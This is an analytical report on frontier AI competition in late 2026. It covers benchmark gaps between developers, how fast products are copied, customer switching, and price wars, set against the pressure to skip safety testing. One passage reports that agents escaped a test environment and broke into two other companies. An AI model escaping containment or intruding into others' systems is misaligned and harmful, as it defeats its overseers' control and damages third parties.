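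B, by contrast, may overestimate A's lead. If it reads that A's research has doubled in speed, it may imagine a lead far larger than three months and drop its own tests to catch up. B also couldn't tell if A had quietly slowed down. Fudenberg and Koh's result in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain, likewise depends on developers being unable to observe each other's progress.

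Vague public statements can make a lead harder to see. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. A rival with only the public statement couldn't tell whether the true figure was 1.2 or 1.97.

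METR's assessment narrowed that uncertainty by estimating Anthropic's pace, and it avoided revealing methods by leaving out most of the evidence. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several organizations lasting access to its internal systems. Such disclosures may reassure rivals if they show a small lead, but could confirm their worst fears if they show a large and growing one.

Danger can also arise before release. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but that the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Safety rules that apply only when a developer releases a model would cover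 neither the break-ins nor any danger from using a model to build its successor.

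## How close the leading models are on public tests

On general rankings in late 2026, the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are a few points apart, or less than about three months of progress. The gaps are often much wider on difficult work such as programming, advanced mathematics and long agent tasks. The best Chinese and open-weight models are probably four to eight months behind the leaders, so claims that they have caught up are exaggerated.

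### Arena scores

In March 2026, Stanford HAI found four companies within 25 Arena points of each other: Anthropic (1,503), xAI (1,495), Google (1,494) and OpenAI (1,481). Alibaba had 1,449 and DeepSeek 1,424, which put all six within 79 points. The top four had been about 97 points apart a year earlier. In early 2023, OpenAI led Google by 205 points, a gap at which OpenAI's model would be expected to win 76% of head-to-head comparisons.

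In March 2026, the best American model led the best Chinese one on Arena by 39 points, or 2.7%. The percentage means little, because Arena adds about 1,000 points to every score for convenience. If it added 2,000, the same votes would produce a lead of 1.6%. A 39-point lead gives the American model an expected win rate of 56% against the Chinese one. Stanford HAI concludes that the gap between the two countries "has effectively closed", but it had grown from only 5 points in February 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 almost matched OpenAI's o1.

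The gap between closed and open-weight models fell from 174 points in May 2023 to 7 in August 2024, after Meta released the largest Llama 3.1 model, but was back up to 49 by March 2026. As the gap widened, the leading closed developers were drawing level with each other.

By late November, new models had taken over the top places. The Chinese technology site IT之家 publishes Arena's weekly results, and IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) gives these scores for 16–22 November:

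| Developer | Overall | Front-end programming | Agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1,527 (Gemini 4 Carbon) | 1,769 (Gemini 4 Carbon) | 18.3% (Gemini 4 Neon) |
| Anthropic | 1,506 (Claude Opus 5.5) | 1,824 (Claude Fable 5.2) | 27.4% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| OpenAI | 1,501 or lower | 1,766 (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 13.9% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Moonshot | 1,488 (Kimi K3) | 1,683 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 3.9% (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |
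| Alibaba | 1,484 (Qwen 3.8 Max) | 1,751 (Qwen4-Max) | 7.3% (Qwen4-Max) |

The agent ranking uses a percentage called net improvement instead of a chess-style rating, so its figures aren't comparable with the other two columns.

On the overall ranking, the best American model again led the best Chinese one by 39 points. The gap was 18 points in early September, when IT之家 listed Claude Fable 5 at 1,507 and Kimi K3 at 1,489. Google then released Gemini 4, while Kimi K3's score hardly changed. Kimi K3's weights are public, so the gap between the best closed and open models was also at most 39 points.

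The other two rankings show much larger differences. In front-end programming (building the part of a website or app that users see), Fable 5.2 led GPT-6.2 Astra by 58 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro by 141. The 141-point lead corresponds to an expected win rate of 69%. Positions on this ranking also change quickly. Kimi K3 was first in July, according to IT之家, but by late November it was 22nd, 165 points behind the leader.

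Arena's overall ranking seems to miss much of the recent progress. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and in November it still had 1,503 points, the same as Fable 5.2, even though it is far behind the Fable models on most other tests. Visitors to the site probably ask many questions that both models answer well, so their votes depend largely on style. Equal scores on this ranking therefore show that the models are about equally pleasant to use for ordinary questions, but are weak evidence of how they compare on harder work.

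### How many months apart developers are

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, is better for measuring lead times because it covers models from several years. By Epoch AI's scores, Anthropic took eleven and a half months to match GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Google took fourteen months, and Alibaba, the first Chinese developer to do so, took eighteen.

Since then the lead on the index has passed between companies ten times, counting OpenAI's return with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have ever held it. OpenAI led for about 80% of the time between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra. Google led twice, for 16 and 23 days, and Anthropic led three times, for less than three months each time. Some of these changes may not be real. Claude 3 Opus, for example, took the lead from GPT-4 by only 0.3 points.

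The table shows each developer's highest score in Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, just before the autumn releases. The last column shows the number of months from the first release of any model with at least that score to the release of the listed model.

| Developer | Model | Score (90% interval) | Points behind the leader | Months behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 (159.3–165.8) | 0 | 0 |
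| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 (159.0–164.9) | 0.8 | 0 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 (154.7–159.7) | 5.2 | 4 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 (155.2–159.6) | 5.4 | 5 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 (154.6–158.3) | 6.1 | 5 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 (154.5–158.3) | 6.3 | 6 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 155.2 (153.5–157.2) | 7.3 | 6 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 (153.4–157.8) | 7.3 | 6 |

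At that point two companies were level, and the other six were close together behind them. Google was in that group, slightly behind Moonshot, though its entry was a model from its smaller and cheaper Flash line.

Chinese developers were closer to the frontier in early 2025 than in the summer of 2026. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, about a month after OpenAI's o1 had first passed R1's level. By November 2025 the best Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, was nearly seven months behind. Kimi K3 cut the lag to a little over four months in July 2026. The gap between the countries is much smaller than in 2023, but it has not shrunk steadily.

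Open-weight models have trailed the leading models by an average of four months and 8 points since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. Kimi K3 narrowed the gap to about five points, and GPT-6 Astra's score of 166 then widened it to nearly nine.

The two averages can be reconciled because the frontier moved faster in early 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points would take almost seven months. But it rose by 8.7 points in the five months between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro, so 8 points represented less time during that period.

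### The autumn 2026 models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later. Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's index and Fable 5.1 scored 164, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. At a rate of 14 points a year, that two-point lead equals less than two months of progress. Later in September, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis scored both models at 53 on its own composite index.

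Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November and took the lead on the Artificial Analysis index with a score of 65, according to Voss's *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance* (2026). Artificial Analysis had changed the tests in its index since September, so this doesn't mean that Anthropic gained twelve points. About a week later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra second with a score of about 62, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 at 59.

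OpenAI had gained five points on this index between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out about two and a half months apart. At that rate, Anthropic's lead was roughly six weeks over OpenAI and two and a half months over Google. These are rough estimates, since one release can change the order. In early September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Google seventh among developers, behind Moonshot and the Chinese company Z.ai. By mid-November, Gemini 4 had lifted it to third.

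According to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), these models also have the two highest scores on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI's page on an older model, *Claude Opus 4.5*, lists a top score of 173. The seven-point difference from Astra's 166 probably overstates the rise, because Epoch AI recalculates all scores as new results come in, and Opus 4.5's score has gone from 150 to 152.

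Chinese models have probably fallen further behind since the summer. GPT-5.4 Pro first passed Kimi K3's score in March, so a developer still at Kimi K3's level in mid-November was eight months behind. Alibaba's newer Qwen4-Max may be closer. It came within 15 points of GPT-6.2 Astra in Arena's front-end ranking, a difference within the margin of error, but its agent score was about half of Astra's.

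### Tests on which one developer was far ahead

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it scored 161 points on Epoch AI's index, one more than GPT-5.5 Pro, according to ProPakistani. But on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of real software engineering tasks, Fable 5 solved 80.3% and GPT-5.5 solved 58.6%, according to LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*.

The gap between the two models on SWE-Bench Pro is too large to be a small difference in ability exaggerated by a steep benchmark. Even if SWE-Bench Pro were as steep as the ARC-AGI puzzles, the gap would still equal about five index points. Anthropic therefore had a real lead in programming, which didn't show in the general index because OpenAI did better on other tests.

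OpenAI has since caught up on some programming tests but not on others. In September, Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra all scored between 67 and 68.1 on Artificial Analysis' index for coding agents, according to figures repeated by Vellum. Fable 5.1 still led GPT-6 Astra by 167 to 164 on Epoch AI's software engineering score. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra did no better than GPT-6 Astra on the coding agent index. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra led the 206-task benchmark in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, but they judged it bad at software engineering.

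A newer test, FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades a model's changes to a program on whether the program's maintainers would accept them. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest result in the comparison that Anthropic published with the model in November. A developer's own comparison is weaker evidence than an independent one, but because the best score is below 50%, the test has plenty of room to show differences between strong models.

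The lead in mathematics changed hands within three months. In June, Fable 5 scored 88% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems, and GPT-5.5 scored about 75%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 98% while Fable 5.1 was still at 88%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

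Leads in narrower skills can be even briefer. On 10 November, Fable 5.2 ranked first in a test of building interactive 3D scenes (EconoTimes, *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo*, 2026). A week later, GPT-6.2 Astra was 47 points ahead of it.

The gap between models on professional work varies greatly with the difficulty of the test. In Stanford HAI's tests of tax, finance and legal reasoning, the top 15 models were sometimes only 3 percentage points apart. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* includes a harder tax test, in which an agent must search a client's records and notice problems the client may have missed. An attempt passes only if it earns at least 95% of the marks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 10.8% of the time, GPT-6 Astra 4.8%, Gemini 4 Argon 3.2% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1.2%.

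Such a strict pass mark can turn a modest difference in quality into a large difference in pass rates. It may be the right standard for tax work, because a return with one serious mistake is not much use. But the ninefold difference between Sonnet 5.5 and DeepSeek's model doesn't mean one is nine times as capable. The DeepSeek model tested was also from the company's cheaper Flash line.

### How tests can make unequal models look equal

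The FrontierMath results show how differences between models' scores shrink near the top of a test's scale. In June, Anthropic's Fable 5 led OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by 13 percentage points and had about half as many wrong answers. In September, OpenAI's Astra led Anthropic's Fable 5.1 by about 10 points but had only a fifth as many wrong answers.

Epoch AI's index calculates the distance between two models from the logarithm of the ratio of their odds of solving a problem. Fable 5's odds were 2.4 times GPT-5.5's in June, and Astra's were about 5.6 times Fable 5.1's in September, so the September gap was nearly twice as large as the June one.

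Vellum's scores of 97.6% for Astra and 87.8% for Fable 5.1 would fit a test of 41 problems, with Astra missing one and Fable 5.1 missing five. Luck could explain part of a four-problem difference. But Astra also set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's combined mathematics score, so its lead was probably real.

#### Leaked questions and tuning

Models can also score well because their training data included the test questions. Suppose one model can solve 80% of new problems and another only 60%, but the second has memorized the answers to half of the test. It gets full marks on that half and 60% on the rest, so both models score 80% overall.

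Developers can also tune a model to a kind of test without seeing the questions. Epoch AI finds some evidence that open-weight developers do this more aggressively. If so, the gap between open and closed models would be larger than Epoch's index shows. Open models lag further behind on benchmarks with private data, which is consistent with this. Artificial Analysis added a benchmark with a private test set to its index in September.

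Arena has no fixed questions to leak, but developers can train models to give the kinds of answers its visitors prefer. In 2025, critics accused Meta of using specially tuned versions of Llama 4 to improve the model's ranking, and of possibly training on benchmark questions. Meta disputed this. Stanford HAI also cites research in which training on more Arena-style data raised scores on tests derived from Arena. A developer that concentrates on style can therefore match a more capable rival's Arena ranking.

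Bad questions can also make the best models' scores bunch together below 100%, because a better model has no advantage on a question whose official answer is wrong. In a review of nine common benchmarks that Stanford HAI cites, between 2% and 42% of questions were invalid.

#### Uncertainty

Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro differed by 0.8 points on Epoch AI's index in September, but the 90% interval for each was about 6 points wide, so the index can't show which is ahead. The result is consistent with exact parity or with either company leading by 2 or 3 points, which would be a lead of about two months.

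A small gap can still be statistically significant if there are enough votes or questions. In November, Gemini 4 Carbon's Arena score was 1,527, plus or minus 10, and Fable 5.2's was 1,503, plus or minus 9. If the two errors are independent, the 24-point difference has a margin of error of about 13 points. Arena's voters therefore preferred Google's model on average, even though Fable 5.2 was ahead on programming, agent tasks and the Artificial Analysis index.

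#### Test conditions and spending

The way an evaluator runs a test can change a model's score by more than the gap between rival models. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% with what the test's operators call a Provider Adapter, according to an October report by EconoTimes. OpenAI's announcement highlighted the higher figure. Comparing that figure with a rival's score in the standard set-up would be very misleading.

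Safety filters also make scores harder to compare. When Fable 5's filter flagged a request, an evaluator could count the refusal as a failure or pass the task to the older Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on about 8% of the tasks in the Artificial Analysis index. If Opus 4.8 solved half of those tasks, the choice would change Fable 5's result by about four percentage points, more than most of the gaps between the leaders on composite indices.

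A model can also match a rival's score by using more computing power on each question. When GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 tied at 53 in September, Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable 5.1 cost $7.63, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). With a limit of $4 per task, they might not have tied. But more effort doesn't always help. Smol AI noted that Claude Opus 5 did better at medium effort than at high effort on the original FrontierCode.

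The choice of benchmarks in a composite index can determine which model leads. On an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis index, Fable 5.1 beat GPT-6 Astra by 66 to 61 (Le Recul, *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1*, 2026). The two models tied on the new version, although neither had changed.

### Where the claims of parity hold

The evidence that the leading models are equally good is strongest for everyday use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, expects most people to notice no appreciable difference between Fable 5.2 and the cheaper Opus 5.5, except on unusually difficult, complex or long tasks. Arena's overall scores have suggested the same about rival companies' models since at least March 2026.

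There is also some evidence of parity in office work, at least between Anthropic and OpenAI. Epoch AI tested models on tasks its staff regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 65% on average. In November, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee. The tasks came from a single organization, but a better model could have scored higher on them, so the tie is more informative than one on a saturated benchmark.

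OpenAI and Anthropic are at parity in general capability only if a difference of a month or two doesn't matter. In late April 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro was nearly 6 points ahead of Anthropic's best public model on Epoch AI's index. Less than seven weeks later, Anthropic's Fable 5 effectively tied it, with a slightly higher score. Google was about five months behind when it released its best model of the summer, and has been close to the other two only since it released Gemini 4.

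The leading models are not close on difficult programming tests. Anthropic has led on most of them since June, although OpenAI matched it on one important index. Chinese and open-weight models also lag behind the frontier on anything much harder than ordinary questions. Kimi K3 came within about four months of the frontier in July, but the American companies had moved well ahead of it again by November.

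## Whether products have become interchangeable to customers

Models that differ on hard programming tests can still be interchangeable to a customer who only asks ordinary questions. The leading developers have usually copied one another's new products within two to seven months. Many businesses now buy from several developers, and those that find it easy to switch move their spending within weeks. Consumers and large companies with contracts probably switch more slowly, but there is less evidence about them.

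### How quickly rivals copy new products

The table below traces five features at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google:

- A reasoning model works through a problem step by step before it answers.
- Computer control lets a model look at a screen, move the mouse and type.
- The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a shared standard for connecting models to outside tools such as calendars and databases.
- A research assistant searches the web and writes a report with citations.
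- A coding agent edits and tests the files of a program by itself.

The dates show when each company first offered the feature to at least some customers or, for MCP, announced support. The brackets show how long after the first of the three companies this was, to the nearest month.

| Feature | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | OpenAI, September 2024 | Google, December 2024 (3) | Anthropic, February 2025 (5) |
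| Computer control | Anthropic, October 2024 | OpenAI, January 2025 (3) | Google, May 2025 (7) |
| MCP | Anthropic, November 2024 | OpenAI, March 2025 (4) | Google, April 2025 (4) |
| Research assistant | Google, December 2024 | OpenAI, February 2025 (2) | Anthropic, April 2025 (4) |
| Coding agent | Anthropic, February 2025 | OpenAI, April 2025 (2) | Google, May 2025 (3) |

On average, the second company took just under three months and the third about five. Smaller companies were sometimes faster. DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model on 20 January 2025 (Taboga, 2026, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*), four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model and a month before Anthropic's. Cognition announced a coding agent, Devin, almost a year before Anthropic released Claude Code.

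The two latest features in the table reached a second company fastest, but all five first appeared within six months of one another, which is too short a period to show a trend. Delays were already short in 2023, when Anthropic and Google each offered a rival chatbot less than four months after ChatGPT appeared, though at first only to a limited number of users. The delays don't seem to have shortened much since.

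Developers can match commercial offers even faster. In June 2026, OpenAI offered businesses two free months of its coding agent, Codex, along with a one-click tool for switching from rival products. Within hours, Anthropic raised Claude Code's weekly usage limits by 50%, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic Coding War* (2026).

A launch date doesn't show that the copy is as good as the original. All the large developers sell coding agents, for example, but their models still score very differently on hard programming tests.

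### Why some features are easy to copy

Anyone with an account can see how a product behaves, so a rival that tries an AI research assistant for a day learns roughly what steps it takes and what customers get from it. DeepSeek's R1 revealed more than most models of its time because it displayed the reasoning behind its answers.

Developers can also copy a rival's model through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of doing this through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and about 16 million exchanges. Taboga describes the claims as contested.

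This kind of copying works less well for long tasks. Suppose a copied model has a 1% chance at each step of doing something the original wouldn't have done. The probability of at least one departure in T steps is

1 − (1 − 0.01)^T

which is about 10% for ten steps and 63% for a hundred. After a departure, the copy may be in a situation that none of its examples covered, so it hasn't learned how to recover. Taboga doesn't consider this decisive, since a copy can still do well on benchmarks.

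Shared standards make copying easier. If three developers each had their own way of connecting to ten outside tools, they would need thirty connections. With one standard, each developer and each tool adds support once, for a total of thirteen implementations. A customer who has set up tools for Claude through MCP can reuse much of that work with a rival's model. Developers also sell to the same customers, who can ask one supplier for whatever another has just released.

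### What is harder to copy

Google can offer Gemini to people who already use Android phones, its search engine or Gmail. Microsoft has brought OpenAI's models to office workers by building them into Word and Excel. A developer without such products has to persuade people to try something new.

Stored history is also hard to move. Google gave Gemini a memory about nine months after OpenAI began testing one in ChatGPT, but a person who switched would still have found the new assistant's memory empty. Switching is hard for businesses too, because they have to set up permissions and test their prompts again.

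Large buyers often have contracts too. They commit to spending millions of dollars a year in exchange for discounts, according to Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic's Hard Cap vs OpenAI's Soft Touch*. But these contracts don't necessarily tie a company to one supplier. That account comes from managers at three software firms that buy from both Anthropic and OpenAI. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* describes Anthropic as strict about discounts once a customer has used up the tokens it bought, which gave OpenAI an opening to be more flexible.

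Even a developer with a very good model may be unable to serve everyone who wants it. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions soon after releasing Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it didn't have enough computing capacity. Kimi K3 also generated text at less than half the speed of Claude Fable 5.

Investors seem to have thought that companies selling little besides models were the easiest to replace. Around Kimi K3's release, shares in the Chinese developers Zhipu (also called Z.ai) and MiniMax fell by 35% and 17% respectively. Shares in Alibaba and Tencent, which have other large businesses, fell by about 1%. Other news also moved markets that week, so Taboga doesn't treat the falls as a measure of the release's effect.

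### Customers who can switch with one line of text

The most detailed evidence on switching comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use most companies' models through a single connection and change models by editing one line of text. Because switching is so easy, Woolf (2026) concludes in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* that AI companies have "little moat", meaning little protection against competitors.

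Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, used OpenRouter's weekly data from February 2024 to October 2026 to track how long a model keeps its customers. Once customers had had a few weeks to adopt it, the typical frontier model lost half of its share of revenue within twelve weeks and about 96% within a year. Other companies' newer models took about four-fifths of the lost share. The loss happened within individual applications, so the same customers were changing models.

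How quickly a frontier model lost usage share depended on the type of work. Its share halved in nine weeks in programming and in seven months in role-play, but did not decline in translation. Perhaps older models already translate well enough that customers have little reason to switch.

A model could lose market share without losing sales because the market was growing quickly. The typical frontier model still on sale a year later earned only 8% less on OpenRouter than it had at first.

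OpenRouter's customers are unusually ready to switch. Zhang and colleagues point out that the data exclude large companies with negotiated contracts, which probably switch more slowly. The data also exclude developers' own consumer apps.

Customers on OpenRouter have also moved a lot of work to cheaper models. Taboga estimates that the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 62% of the tokens there in January 2026 and 23% in July. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars.

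But the four companies' own traffic almost tripled over those six months, and businesses still spend far more on closed models than on open ones. Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) puts open models at 19% of business usage but only 4% of spending. Businesses seem to be giving cheap models a lot of additional work while still paying for the leading ones.

### Companies that buy from several suppliers

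The payments company Ramp counts how many of its business customers pay each AI developer in a given month. The sample covers more than 85,000 American businesses and leans toward fast-growing technology companies (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). Free use and the size of each payment don't affect the count.

| Month in 2026 | Paid Anthropic | Paid OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| January | 19.5% | 35.9% |
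| April | 34.4% | 32.3% |
| June | 42.4% | 39.5% |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% |

The January figures come from *Anthropic's breakout month* (Kharazian, 2026) and the April figures from *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (Axios, 2026). The June figures come from *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (Ramp) and the October figures from *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026).

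Both companies' figures rose by about seven percentage points between April and May, which looks more like a change in Ramp's method or sample than the result of one month's sales. The gap between them is therefore more reliable than either company's rise. Anthropic went from 16 points behind OpenAI in January to 4 points ahead in October.

Much of this growth came from companies that pay both. In early 2026, 16% of businesses did so, twice the share a year earlier. Kharazian suggested two explanations. Different teams might prefer different models, in which case the overlap would last, or companies might be trying out a second supplier before choosing one, in which case it would shrink.

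The overlap between Anthropic's and OpenAI's business customers seems to have grown. In October, 56.8% of businesses paid for any AI product, 44.8% paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI. At least 28.6% must therefore have paid both, or at least half of those that paid for AI. A company with both suppliers can move work from one to the other without signing a new contract.

In June, only 5.8% of businesses that paid for AI used services that give access to many developers' models, up from 4.5% in January. Of that group, 96.4% also paid OpenAI or Anthropic directly. But these businesses spent heavily, with a median of $248 per employee, against about $11 for all businesses that paid for AI.

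Heavy users matter most to developers' revenue. The top 1% of Ramp's customers account for 80% of what its customers spend on OpenAI and Anthropic. Wallstreetcn's *AI交易裂缝扩大* (2026) reports, citing Anthropic's prospectus, that two customers supplied nearly a quarter of the company's revenue in 2025. A developer could therefore lose a lot of revenue if a few large customers switched.

### How business spending moved in 2026

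Whether Anthropic gained or lost ground to OpenAI during 2026 depends on the measure of spending. The OpenRouter and Ramp figures below come from ifeng's *AI价格战升温* (2026), which retells a Wall Street Journal report. The Menlo Ventures row is calculated from each company's share of business spending on model access, as reported by Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor.

| Source | Whose spending | Anthropic's share of spending on the two companies |
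|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | About 120,000 businesses, mainly AI start-ups | 75% early in the year, about 50% in September |
| Ramp | 70,000 customers, mainly fast-growing technology companies | Briefly below 50% in mid-September, then just above it |
| Menlo Ventures | Businesses' spending on model access | 60% in 2025, 64% in 2026 |

The difference may arise partly because OpenRouter's customers can leave at any time, while the Menlo Ventures figures probably include more large companies with contracts. The periods also differ, and a comparison of whole years can hide a decline since the spring.

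Several customers told the Wall Street Journal why they had moved. Reevo, a start-up that makes sales software, was shifting to OpenAI to save money and to depend less on one supplier. Retool, which makes tools for building software, now mostly uses OpenAI's models and estimates that they cost it about 20% less than Anthropic's. Retool also objected to Anthropic keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, because its own contracts promise deletion. Anthropic later gave some customers control over the stored data.

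Reliability may also matter. When Anthropic first passed OpenAI in Ramp's count, *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* warned that the lead might not last, partly because Claude had been having frequent outages.

A third supplier can gain quickly too. The share of Ramp's customers that paid SpaceXAI rose from 4.1% in September to 6.3% in October. In late November, after Google released Gemini 4 Neon, OpenRouter's customers began spending more on Google's models than on Anthropic's. On one Sunday, Google received 51.5% of what they spent on the two companies' models, up more than ten percentage points from a week before, according to 中财网's *Gemini模型表现突出 谷歌AI支出反超Anthropic* (2026). OpenRouter's head of insights attributed the gain mainly to Gemini's performance on complex coding and less to its price.

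### The consumer market

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. In October, Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced that the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. The two figures aren't comparable, because a person who opens an app once a month is included in the monthly count but not in most weekly counts. If half of Gemini's monthly users opened it in a typical week, the app would have about 500 million weekly users, less than half of OpenAI's total.

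ChatGPT and Gemini have both grown quickly. ChatGPT had just over 800 million weekly users in December 2025, according to OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025), and Gemini had 650 million monthly users in October 2025. Gemini's growth therefore doesn't show that people are leaving ChatGPT. Many people probably use both or are new to AI.

Consumers have less reason to switch than programmers do. Many use free versions, so a cut in token prices saves them nothing, and most would struggle to tell which leading model is better. Developers usually make a new model the default in their own apps, so people get the improvement without choosing it. If rival apps are about equally good, habit and a familiar chat history are enough to keep people from switching.

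Consumer habits also affect business sales. OpenAI argues that people who use ChatGPT at home have sped up its adoption at work. This effect would help OpenAI and Google more than Anthropic, although Anthropic has gained business customers faster than either.

### How far a small advantage moves customers

Zhang and colleagues estimated how capability and price affect a model's share of usage on OpenRouter. They measured capability in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the models on sale differ. They estimated that an advantage of a tenth of a standard deviation would raise a small model's share by about 30%, as much as cutting its price by about a third.

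The comparison probably understates the effect of price, because expensive models may attract customers with advantages that the researchers couldn't measure. Another study of OpenRouter, *State of AI* (2026), also found that price had little effect on demand overall, but hobbyists and automated systems were very sensitive to it. Companies with critical tasks were willing to pay more.

These results help to show how much revenue a developer could lose by delaying a model for safety testing. At the typical rate, a frontier model loses about 40% of its share of OpenRouter revenue in two months. A developer that held back its next model for that long would lose much of that share to rivals, and would lose more in programming. Programming is also where AI developers have the most revenue at stake, since engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department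 in October.

But customers who leave quickly can also come back quickly. Google regained ground on OpenRouter with one good release, and OpenAI's lead in spending among Ramp's customers lasted less than a week. A developer that can survive a few weak months may lose some revenue from a late release without permanently losing the customers. The pressure to hurry is stronger if a rival could use those months to sign customers to long contracts or become part of their daily work.

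## How price competition developed and what it does to developers' finances

In the summer of 2026, customers' readiness to switch led to a price war. Between late June and the end of September, the cost of a long coding session on OpenAI's Sol models fell by about three-quarters. On Anthropic's Opus models, it fell by half in two months. The cuts have reduced margins, but both companies are still developing new frontier models.

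### Why prices fall toward the cost of serving

Training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion, but each request adds a small cost, mainly for chips and electricity. Economists call this the marginal cost. As in the Bertrand paradox, developers with equally good models keep undercutting each other until the price is close to the marginal cost.

Training costs don't stop prices from falling, because the developer has already paid them by the time it sets a price. If serving a million tokens costs $2, selling them for $2.10 leaves the developer ten cents better off, however much the training run cost.

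Developers also have to recover the cost of training. Suppose a developer spends $3 billion training a model and $2 serving each million tokens. If it charges $5 per million tokens, it keeps $3 and has to sell a quadrillion tokens to recover the training cost. If it charges $2.10, it keeps 10 cents and has to sell 30 quadrillion. It has to sell them before customers switch to newer models.

Developers hope that growing use will make up for lower prices, but use has to grow faster than prices fall. If the price in this example drops by 30%, from $5 to $3.50, the profit on each million tokens halves, and the developer has to sell twice as many tokens to make the same total profit. If the price falls to $2, the developer makes no profit however many tokens it sells.

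### What keeps prices up

Computing power is scarce, so a developer whose chips are all busy has to rent more at short notice to serve the customers that a price cut would bring. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that short-term computing power costs "significantly" more than Anthropic's multi-year deals, according to the company's listing documents. Suppose a developer can serve a million tokens for $2 on chips it has under contract, but for $4 on chips it rents at short notice. If it charges $3, it loses $1 on every million tokens it serves on the rented chips, even if it still makes a profit overall.

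Customers also pay more for a better model, sometimes much more for one that is only slightly better. In late September, OpenAI charged five times as much for output and new input on GPT-6 Astra as on GPT-6.1 Sol, which it described as nearly as intelligent (OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*).

Finally, developers may be reluctant to start a price war. Suppose two of them each sell 100 trillion tokens a month at a profit of $3 per million, or $300 million. If one cuts its price by $1 and takes the whole market, it earns $400 million a month until the other follows. After that, they share the market again and earn $200 million each. If the rival takes a month to respond, the first developer gains $100 million and loses it again the next month. If the rival responds the same day, the first developer gains nothing. Developers who watch each other closely can therefore keep prices steady without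 discussing it.

That restraint is fragile when open-weight models are available, because no single company can decide to keep their price up.

### The long fall, and the rise in spring 2026

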